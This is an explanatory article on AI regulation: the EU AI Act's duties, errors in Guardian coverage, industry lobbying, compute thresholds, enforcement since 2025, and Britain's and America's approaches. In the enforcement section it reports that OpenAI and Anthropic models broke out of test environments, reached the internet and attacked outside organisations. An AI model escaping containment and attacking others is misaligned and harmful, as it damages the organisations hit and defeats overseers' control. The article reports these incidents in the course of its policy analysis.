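# Alex Hern on AI regulation: the EU AI Act and the British and American approaches

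## Hern's coverage and what the EU AI Act requires

Alex Hern is a journalist who writes about artificial intelligence for The Economist. He previously covered technology at the Guardian for 11 years and was its UK technology editor, according to SXSW London's biography page, *Alex Hern*. Governments first tried seriously to regulate AI in 2023 and 2024, his last two years at the Guardian. The European Union passed the EU AI Act, a long and detailed law that sets duties according to the risk a system or model poses. Britain left regulation to its existing regulators for the time being, and the United States relied mostly on executive action and promises from companies.

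Hern's own opinions on regulation appeared mostly in TechScape, the Guardian's weekly technology newsletter, but other people wrote for it too. His colleague Dan Milmo wrote the June 2023 edition about the Act, "Can the EU bring law and order to AI?" Milmo and Lisa O'Carroll, another Guardian reporter, also wrote much of the paper's news coverage of the law. The Economist does not sign its articles, so an article there counts as Hern's view only if he put his name to it or said the same thing on a podcast or on stage.

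Hern's most useful piece on the content of the Act is "What will the EU's proposed act to regulate AI mean for consumers?", an explainer he wrote with Milmo in March 2024. It is meant for ordinary readers and contains little opinion. It is mostly accurate, but it has four errors, and a reader who relied on it would misunderstand some of the Act's duties.

### The route to a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), the chatbot's popularity took legislators by surprise. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 was the first draft to take full account of it. Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission then negotiated the final text in private talks known as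 a trilogue. They reached a political deal in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May, according to European Sources Online's chronology, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### What the Act covers

Milmo and Hern started with the definition of AI, which determines who the Act applies to. The Council of the European Union's text of the Act, as adopted, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after release, but it doesn't have to. The inference requirement excludes programs that only apply rules a person wrote, but the definition covers chatbots and tools that sift job applications.

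The Act does not cover systems built solely for scientific research, testing before a product reaches the market (unless it takes place in real-world conditions), or private use at home. The contentious exemption is for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The explainer reported an objection from AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that campaigns on automated decisions, which feared that this exemption would let governments avoid the rules.

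The wording gives AlgorithmWatch some support. The national security exemption applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so it covers a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. The word "exclusively" narrows it, since a surveillance tool that the security services share with the ordinary police should still fall under the Act. The gap also has a constitutional basis. As the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the EU has only the powers its members have given it, and they kept internal security for themselves. Brussels probably could not have gone much further, but the Act has no procedure of its own for testing whether a government has applied the national security label honestly.

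### Banned uses and the police

Article 5 bans outright the sale or use of AI that manipulates people into significant harm, or that exploits their age, disability or poverty to cause such harm. It also bans social scoring, predicting crime from someone's personality, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, reading emotions at work or school, and sorting people by biometric data to guess their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation.

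Most of these bans are narrower than they sound. The ban on predicting crime applies only to assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a system that helps officers weigh evidence they already hold is still legal. Emotion recognition is still lawful in shops, and in offices if the purpose is medical or safety-related. Social scoring is unlawful only when it leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate to the behaviour or unrelated to the setting the data came from.

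Live facial recognition in public places was one of the hardest-fought parts of the law. The Act bans the police from using it and then lets them use it for three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

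A police force can invoke one of these only if its country has passed a law allowing such use. The force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency it can start first and request permission within 24 hours, but if permission is refused, it must stop at once and delete everything. These safeguards are real, but they depend heavily on national law and on how readily judges grant permission.

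The Act treats searching recorded footage for a face as high-risk but does not ban it. For most people caught on camera, though, it makes little practical difference whether the search happens live or an hour later.

### A high-risk example: sifting job applications

Most of the Act deals with high-risk systems, which are legal but closely regulated. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it has a use listed in an annex to the Act. The listed uses include exam marking, credit scoring, border control, running water and electricity supplies, and recruitment, for which the annex expressly mentions filtering job applications.

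Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. The software company is the "provider" and the supermarket is the "deployer", and each has its own duties.

The provider might first argue that its tool is not high-risk. A listed system is exempt from that category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting files by date. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and ranking candidates by how well they are likely to do the job is almost certainly profiling. A provider that does qualify must still document its reasoning and register the tool publicly.

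Otherwise the provider has a good deal to do before the first sale:

- It sets up a process for finding and reducing risks, and keeps it running for as long as the tool is in use.
- It checks its training data for bias. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and as free of errors as possible. If nothing else will reveal the bias, the provider may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, and must delete it afterwards.
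- It writes technical documentation, and builds the tool so that it logs events automatically.
- It tells the buyer how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.
- It designs the tool so that a person can understand the rankings, overrule them or switch the thing off.

The provider then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark, and registers the tool in the EU database.

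The supermarket has to follow the instructions and put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. If it has reason to think the tool is endangering people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform both the provider and the authorities. It does not have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment, which the Act requires only of public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools.

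If the supermarket sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs instead of using the specialist tool, it changes the chatbot's purpose in a way that makes it a high-risk system. Under Article 25, the supermarket then becomes the provider and takes on all the obligations listed above. Many personnel departments have presumably done something similar without realising it.

Critics object less to this list than to who checks compliance with it. No outside body reviews the provider's assessment of a recruitment tool before the tool goes on sale. The Act leaves the detailed meaning of phrases such as "sufficiently representative" to technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. Kaminski and Selbst describe the result as a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft body of standards, and think it threatens the law's substance and legitimacy. During the drafting, civil society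 groups made the related complaint that product safety law is poorly suited to protecting rights. Gstrein and colleagues call the final text a hybrid, mostly product safety with some rights protection added.

This criticism seems right for the recruitment tool. People can tell when a kettle electrocutes someone, but a ranking can be unfair to thousands of applicants without any of them being able to tell. Kaminski and Selbst slightly overstate the case when they also say that the Act contains no individual right of redress. A rejected applicant can complain to the national authority under Article 85, and can ask the employer under Article 86 to explain the part the system played. But neither article entitles the applicant to compensation or a second interview, which they would have to seek under discrimination or data protection law.

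The explainer's first error is the deadline for high-risk systems. Milmo and Hern wrote that those responsible for these systems would have three years to comply. Under the Act as adopted, that period applied only to AI in regulated products, while the recruitment tool and the other listed uses had two years. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the provision with calendar dates added, gives 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. An employer who relied on the Guardian would therefore have planned to comply a year late. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, has since moved the deadline for listed uses to December 2027, so that employer would now comply in time.

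The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards or if it is meant for public authorities.

### General-purpose models

Models such as the one behind ChatGPT do not fit this scheme well, because it sorts systems by purpose. Parliament's 2023 draft used the term "foundation models" for large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead and puts these models in two tiers.

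All providers in the first tier must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The copyright policy must include a way to detect and respect opt-outs by publishers that have reserved their rights against text and data mining.

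Milmo and Hern wrongly told readers that open-source models would be exempt from the copyright requirement. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official page with the text as it stood in July 2026, shows that providers of free and open-source models are excused from the first two duties, on documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. This is the most consequential of the four errors, because a novelist or newspaper reading the explainer would have thought that the copyright requirement did not cover open models. Even the documentation exemption does not apply to models in the second tier.

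That tier covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Providers of these models must also test them adversarially (have people try to make them misbehave), assess and reduce risks at the scale of the whole EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

The test in the European Commission's *Article 51* is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The explainer said that the assessment would depend on how human-like a model's intelligence was, but the law contains no such criterion. A model that was excellent at designing proteins and writing code but very bad at conversation could qualify. The standard also changes as models improve, and what counted as the most advanced in 2024 is ordinary now.

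In practice, a model's classification depends largely on how much computation was used to train it, because the law presumes high-impact capabilities above a set threshold. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that the model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The phrase "human-like intelligence" was presumably meant to spare readers these details, but it suggests that officials in Brussels are measuring intelligence, when most of the time they are measuring training computation.

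### Labels and fines

The rules on deepfakes are simpler, and apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a realistic fake image, recording or video must say so. Obvious satire and art need only a notice that does not spoil the work. Companies whose tools generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as AI-generated in a way that machines can detect. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, an exception newspapers can use.

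Fines come in three bands, each with a cap in euros and a cap as a share of worldwide annual turnover. The higher cap applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35m or 7% |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and deepfake labels | €15m or 3% |
| Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5m or 1% |

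The explainer put the last figure at 1.5%, probably taking it from the announcement of the December 2023 deal, which gave the same number. For a large company with a turnover of €2bn, the mistake raises the maximum fine from €20m to €30m. For one with a turnover below €500m it makes no difference, because €7.5m is the higher figure either way. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) records that Parliament's lawyers had not finished revising the text when the article appeared, but that stage is for tidying the language and does not normally change a percentage.

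Providers of general-purpose models are supervised by the Commission instead of national authorities, and face fines of up to €15m or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them started a year later. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. That deadline applies to the chatbots most of the explainer's readers were using in March 2024, more than three years earlier.

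## Industry pressure over the rules for foundation models

The companies that build general-purpose models spent much of 2023 trying to shape these duties. In May, Hern covered a short note in which OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international regulator for "superintelligent" AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The regulator would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They thought AI could exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, but they opposed halting development, which they said would require "something like a global surveillance regime".

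Altman was less keen on the AI Act, which Parliament was already drafting. According to *Byte by byte*, a study of lobbying published by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, he said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He later withdrew the threat. Someone can fear future machines and still think a particular law is badly written, but the Act was likely to cost OpenAI money fairly soon, while an agency for superintelligence would have cost it nothing in 2023.

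In a March 2024 explainer, Hern and Milmo reported a similar split across the industry, with large technology companies backing the Act in public and attacking its details in private. One private complaint was that the EU's limit on training computation was well below the American one, which might drive companies to the United States. By then the industry had lost the bigger argument over whether the Act should regulate models at all.

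### The fight of November and December 2023

Much of the detail about that argument comes from Euractiv, a Brussels news site, and from Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained companies' position papers through freedom of information requests. In March 2023 the two MEPs leading Parliament's work proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. In June Parliament voted instead for a separate set of duties for foundation models. By October the trilogue negotiators were considering a top tier of "very capable" models, with regular checks by independent auditors.

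Mistral AI, a French start-up of 18 people, was one of the most prominent European opponents of the rules. It launched in May 2023 and raised €105m within four weeks, and the French government hoped it would produce a European ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained his position in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Mensch argued that governments don't regulate the programming language C just because criminals can write malware in it, but instead ban the malware and strengthen the networks. He saw a language model as a more abstract tool for programming computers, so he wanted the law to regulate its uses, not the "engine".

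The comparison with C is weak. A programming language does nothing harmful until someone writes a harmful program, whereas a model comes with abilities and biases from its training that a buyer cannot easily inspect. If the law covered only uses, a supermarket that used a model to rank job applicants would be responsible for it without having seen its training data.

Mistral had influential supporters, though. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, wrote that the proposed rules would effectively ban European language models. He also helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies, which warned of disproportionate costs and a productivity gap with the United States. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

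The negotiators reached a compromise in December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarises Euractiv's report of the text. The compromise kept the two tiers and set the threshold between them at 10^25 operations of training computation. The AI Office, the Commission's new enforcement body, could move other models into the upper tier using criteria such as the number of business users. The text already included the copyright duty for open-source models, which the Guardian explainer did not mention in March.

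Mistral therefore lost the argument over the principle but gained some time. When the negotiators struck the deal, only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were above the threshold, according to *AISN #29*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If that rough estimate is right, Mistral had a model above the threshold within three months of the deal.

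### How the compute threshold works

The threshold is based on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, not the speed of the computers. Each operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication or addition. The Act sets the threshold at 10^25, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at which companies had to report to the American government at 10^26.

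Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the total. The size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and the text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

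training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI's estimate is the same. Llama 3.1's training compute was therefore almost four times the EU threshold but only a little over a third of the American one. Meta would have crossed the EU threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens, and would have needed about 41 trillion to cross the American one.

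So the private complaint to Milmo and Hern was right about the numbers, but a tenfold gap does not last long in this industry. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a growth rate of 4.6 times a year for the largest training runs, so a tenfold increase takes about 18 months. The first model in its data above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked Biden's order.

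The threshold is simple to state but hard for outsiders to check, because many companies no longer publish their compute figures. Epoch AI often has to infer compute from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch could not say with confidence whether another 22 models were above or below the EU line. Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, since a developer with better methods can get the same ability with less compute.

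### Three claims in Hern's reporting

In May 2024 Hern reported that the EU limit already covered "hundreds of companies". That figure was far too high. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above the limit, from 12 companies. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* put the number in 2024 at "a few". Even a limit of 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times lower, would not have covered hundreds of companies. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above that level and another 86 that might be.

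"Already" was also wrong, because the duties for these models would not take effect for more than a year. "Hundreds" may eventually be right for the number of models, if not of companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU limit by the end of 2028. The Commission will then have to raise the limit or supervise many models that are far from the most advanced.

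European legislators wrote the 10^25 threshold into the Act and gave the Commission the power to amend it, while the American threshold came from the president's order. Hern's reporting also wrongly said that the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the thresholds. This makes the institutes sound like regulators, but most of them could not compel a company to do anything.

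Third, the industry warned that companies could escape the rules by moving west. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. If Mistral moved to California and kept selling to French banks, it would have the same duties as before and would also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

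A company can avoid the AI Act by not selling in Europe, as Altman briefly threatened, but it would give up a very large market. Companies are more likely to delay releases there. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, suggests that some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work. Moving west could still make sense for other reasons, such as investors or cheaper electricity, but it does little to help a company avoid the Act.

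### Did lobbying bend the law?

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI. Two-thirds of these (185) were with industry, up from 56% in 2019–2022. The busiest month was March 2023, when the lead MEPs made their high-risk proposal.

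These figures show that industry had much more access than anyone else, but not what the companies said or whether they changed anyone's mind. Some imbalance is normal, since a law about companies' products affects many companies. The parliamentary figures also stop on 12 October 2023, before the most intense part of the dispute, and neither count covers meetings with the French, German and Italian governments, which were the source of the resistance.

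*Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a statement Corporate Europe Observatory issued during the final talks, went further and called the three governments' turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". This overstates Big Tech's role. France and Germany had their own reasons to protect Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha, and Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said openly that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home. Lobbying by Mistral, which is not a Big Tech company, probably did matter in Paris, given who its adviser was.

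The position papers are better evidence than the meeting counts, because they can be compared with the law that followed.

| What companies asked for in 2023 | What the Act says |
|---|---|
| No special tier for the most advanced models (Google) | The tier exists, with duties on testing, risk and security |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft) | Every provider must publish a summary of its training content |
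| No transparency duties for AI-generated text (Google, Microsoft) | Chatbots must identify themselves, and providers must mark generated text |
| No reference to independent experts in the rules for models (Microsoft) | Providers can test their own models, though the Commission can also evaluate them |
| Providers judge for themselves whether a system is high-risk (Microsoft and others) | Allowed for listed uses, but not for profiling, and the provider must document and register its decision |

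The companies lost the first three and largely won the last two, both of which concern who checks compliance. Lobbying seems to have done little to keep duties out of the Act, but it may well have made those duties easier to satisfy on paper. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and the Commission itself proposed the compromise on high-risk systems, over the objections of Parliament's lawyers.

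The press first reported the plan for tiers on 17 October 2023, but Microsoft had already sent member states a paper, dated 13 October, arguing that the Act should cover only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the company had inside knowledge of the talks, which seems likely.

### Two opposite accusations of distraction

Max Tegmark, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks industry pressure changed the subject of the debate as well as the details of the law. His organisation led the 2023 call for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, he told Hern that big technology companies had distracted the world from the risk of human extinction. The Guardian published the interview as *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024).

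Tegmark cited the summit as evidence, since only one of its three high-level groups dealt directly with safety, and that group also covered privacy and jobs. He compared this with tobacco. The first journal articles linking smoking to lung cancer came out in 1955, he said, but regulation took until 1980 because the industry worked so hard to distract people.

Tegmark's critics make the reverse accusation, that companies talk about extinction so that politicians will neglect the harm AI does now. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a version of this argument for AlgorithmWatch and also compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In his account, cigarette makers said the evidence of harm was too weak, whereas AI companies exaggerate a future harm and present themselves as the only people able to control it. He points out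 that the Commission's 2021 documents did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's warning about extinction and, moments later, praising voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

Tegmark told Hern that the theory was "galaxy-brained", since it meant Altman had tried to avoid regulation by telling everyone that his product might kill them and then encouraging campaigners to raise the alarm. He argued that a technology executive who wanted to stop would be replaced, so only governments can impose safety on everybody. He also denied that anyone has to choose between addressing bias and addressing extinction. Ignoring extinction because of bias, he said, would be like ignoring climate change because a hurricane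 is due this year.

The fight over the AI Act gives Tegmark's critics little support. The papers that Corporate Europe Observatory describes are about copyright, labels, auditors and energy use. If companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would spare them regulation, it did not work in Brussels, which created a tier for the most dangerous models and kept the rules on present harms. Several of the largest companies did not talk this way. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI.

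But Tegmark's accusation isn't well supported either. The agenda in Seoul broadened, as he said, but governments have ordinary reasons to care about jobs and privacy, and he gave Hern no evidence that companies had asked for the change. The simplest explanation of the lobbying is that companies opposed the rules that would cost them the most, whatever risk those rules addressed.

### The rules in practice since August 2025

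Independent experts drew up a code of practice for the Commission to explain how providers could meet their duties. The Commission published it in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a third chapter on safety and security only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but following the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the law.

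According to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), the first signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic is also on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act. The number of signatories is not very informative, since the list has had 28 names at one time and 21 at another, and most of the names that disappeared were obscure. Mistral's signature is more interesting because its chief executive had said that nothing about foundation models justified changing the regulatory framework.

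For the first year, the Commission could only talk to companies about compliance. In August 2026 it gained the power to fine them, demand documents, evaluate models and restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit responsible has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and supervises some of the richest companies in the world. A panel of 60 outside scientists supports it.

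The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin checked whether providers had published the required summaries of their training content. It found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax. Google and Microsoft had failed to keep the disclosure rule out of the Act, but many providers were ignoring it a year after it took effect.

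The first serious test of the Act's enforcement concerns attacks by AI models on outside organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, but the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

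Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not neglect fundamental rights by spending its resources only on hacking and loss of control. This is a more practical version of the complaint about distraction, and it is reasonable given that the unit has 36 staff.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and pre-release testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts have questioned this. During the 2023 talks, Microsoft asked for an exemption for models not yet on the market, though member states also wanted to protect research. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but an accidental break-in is hard to describe as a test. The answer may depend largely on whether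 the models were already on sale in Europe when they escaped.

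## Britain's choice to wait, compared with Brussels and Washington

No British body has powers over model providers like those the European Commission gained in August 2026. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose not to create such powers in its March 2023 white paper (a policy plan), and on 6 February 2024 ministers announced that they would keep waiting. Hern attacked that decision the same day in the TechScape edition "Why is the UK so slow to regulate AI?"

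### Hern's argument

Hern started with the white paper, in which the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. Heywood (2024), in a briefing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, names the regulators for data protection, financial services, competition and medicines among those involved. None of them got new powers, so if a bank's chatbot treated customers unfairly, the financial regulator could act only under the rules it already had. The principles wouldn't help if those rules didn't cover the problem.

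Hern noted that ministers had since found £10m to train and equip regulators, nearly £90m for research hubs and £2m for projects on what responsible AI means. They accepted that the most advanced systems might need binding rules, but put those off. The government had also wanted AI companies and the creative industries to agree on a code for using copyrighted work in training, but the talks collapsed. Hern concluded that ministers were avoiding hard choices and presenting this as leadership.

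The UK government's press release for the announcement, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, mostly supports Hern. The headline figure is "over £100 million", but less than a tenth of that was for regulators, who had to share it across fields from telecoms to education. Hern's list omitted a partnership with the United States, which the £90m also covered, and £19m for 21 projects meant to speed up the use of trustworthy AI. But all of this spending supported research and business, and none of it gave a regulator any authority.

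Hern's case is most persuasive on copyright. Waiting usually keeps a government's options open, but here it helped AI companies, which could go on training models while writers and musicians had to sue or hope for a law.

Hern wasn't alone in objecting to the white paper. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI regulation in the UK* called the refusal to give regulators new powers "particularly troublesome" when companies were already building large language models into their products with little oversight.

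### The case for waiting

The government also had a serious case for waiting. Ministers said that AI was changing quickly, that nobody fully understood the risks or the best remedies, and that "quick-fix" rules would soon be out of date. The first draft of the EU AI Act, for example, was out of date once ChatGPT appeared. UKTN's *The UK has a late-mover advantage in AI regulation* (2024), an opinion article, cast the EU as the hare and Britain as the tortoise. A country that legislates later can see which rules worked elsewhere and copy only those.

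Existing regulators also know their sectors. The medicines regulator already understands how a diagnostic tool can harm a patient, while a new AI regulator would have to learn the risks in medicine, banking, hiring and every other field from scratch. This argument is weaker for general-purpose models, which don't belong to any one sector. A flaw in one model can affect a hospital, a bank and a school at once, and no single regulator is responsible for the model itself. The government accepted this in February 2024, when it made the case for future binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable systems.

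Ministers could also have argued that Britain has little power to make the leading developers change their models. Those developers are in the United States and China, and if British rules are too demanding, they can release a model late in Britain or not at all and lose only a fairly small market.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who co-wrote a 2017 review of AI for the government, also preferred the British approach to the EU's.

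Hern conceded in the same newsletter that haste has costs. His example was a Facebook rule that banned fake videos made with AI but not equally misleading ones made with ordinary editing. The rule targeted the technology that worried people at the time, although the harm came from the deception. The AI Act has a similar gap, because its labelling duty for deepfakes applies only to content made or altered with AI. A person who slows down a genuine clip to make a politician sound drunk does not have to label it under the Act. The EU would need a new law to close this gap, whereas Facebook can change its rules whenever it likes.

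### Three approaches in early 2024

When Hern wrote, the EU had agreed its Act but not yet adopted it, and President Biden's executive order was three months old.

| | Binding or voluntary | Who enforces | What triggers a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding, once the Act's deadlines pass | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | What a system is for, or how capable a model is |
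| Britain | No binding rules specific to AI, only principles applied under existing law | Sector regulators. The AI Safety Institute tests models but cannot block them | A breach of existing law, such as data protection or equality law |
| United States | Binding reports to the government, with other safety promises voluntary | The Department of Commerce | Training a model above the compute threshold, or owning a very large computing cluster |

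Biden's order was much narrower than the Act. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies training very large models had to tell the government that they were doing so, how they protected the models, and what their safety tests had found, but they did not need permission to release anything. The rest of the order was mostly instructions to federal agencies.

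The order was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Congress had not passed a law to keep its reporting requirement in force. Some states acted instead, and in September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

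The EU's law has outlasted Biden's order, but the EU has not kept to its original timetable. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards detailing how companies could meet the high-risk duties. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Companies therefore faced duties from August 2026 without those standards. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

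Parliament and the member states had already agreed on the delay and the new dates when their talks broke down after 12 hours, in the early hours of 29 April 2026, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. They disagreed about AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, toys, cars and industrial machinery. Parliament wanted only the existing product rules to apply, but the member states were reluctant to exempt so much, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). More than 40 civil society organisations had complained to Parliament that the package weakened protections for fundamental rights.

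Without a deal, the original deadline would have remained in place, and companies that had counted on a postponement would have had about three months to comply. The two sides reached an agreement in May, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

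The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, its press release on the final vote, sets out the result:

- The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment tool, apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
- The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission can write AI safety requirements under the EU's machinery law instead.
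- For products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can limit the Act where product law already has similar requirements for AI.
- A new ban covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies from December 2026.

Parliament got its exemption for machinery and a weaker arrangement for other products. The ban on sexual deepfakes was the least contentious part. Legislators added it after people used xAI's Grok chatbot in late 2025 to undress others in photographs.

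Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only postponed the problem. She thinks the Act overregulates, and from that point of view she is mostly right, because the high-risk duties survive for most systems. But the delay has a real effect on someone whom a recruitment tool unfairly rejects in early 2027, before those duties apply. The delay may also be too short, since by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

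### Why Britain still has no general AI law

Labour won the 2024 election having promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced them. Parliament has legislated against particular abuses, such as sexual deepfakes. In November 2026, however, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

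The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has more than 100 technical specialists and an international reputation, but it depends on companies' cooperation. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including no legal power to examine a model before release, no duty on developers to report incidents, and no power to stop a deployment. The committee recommended legislation and an international convention.

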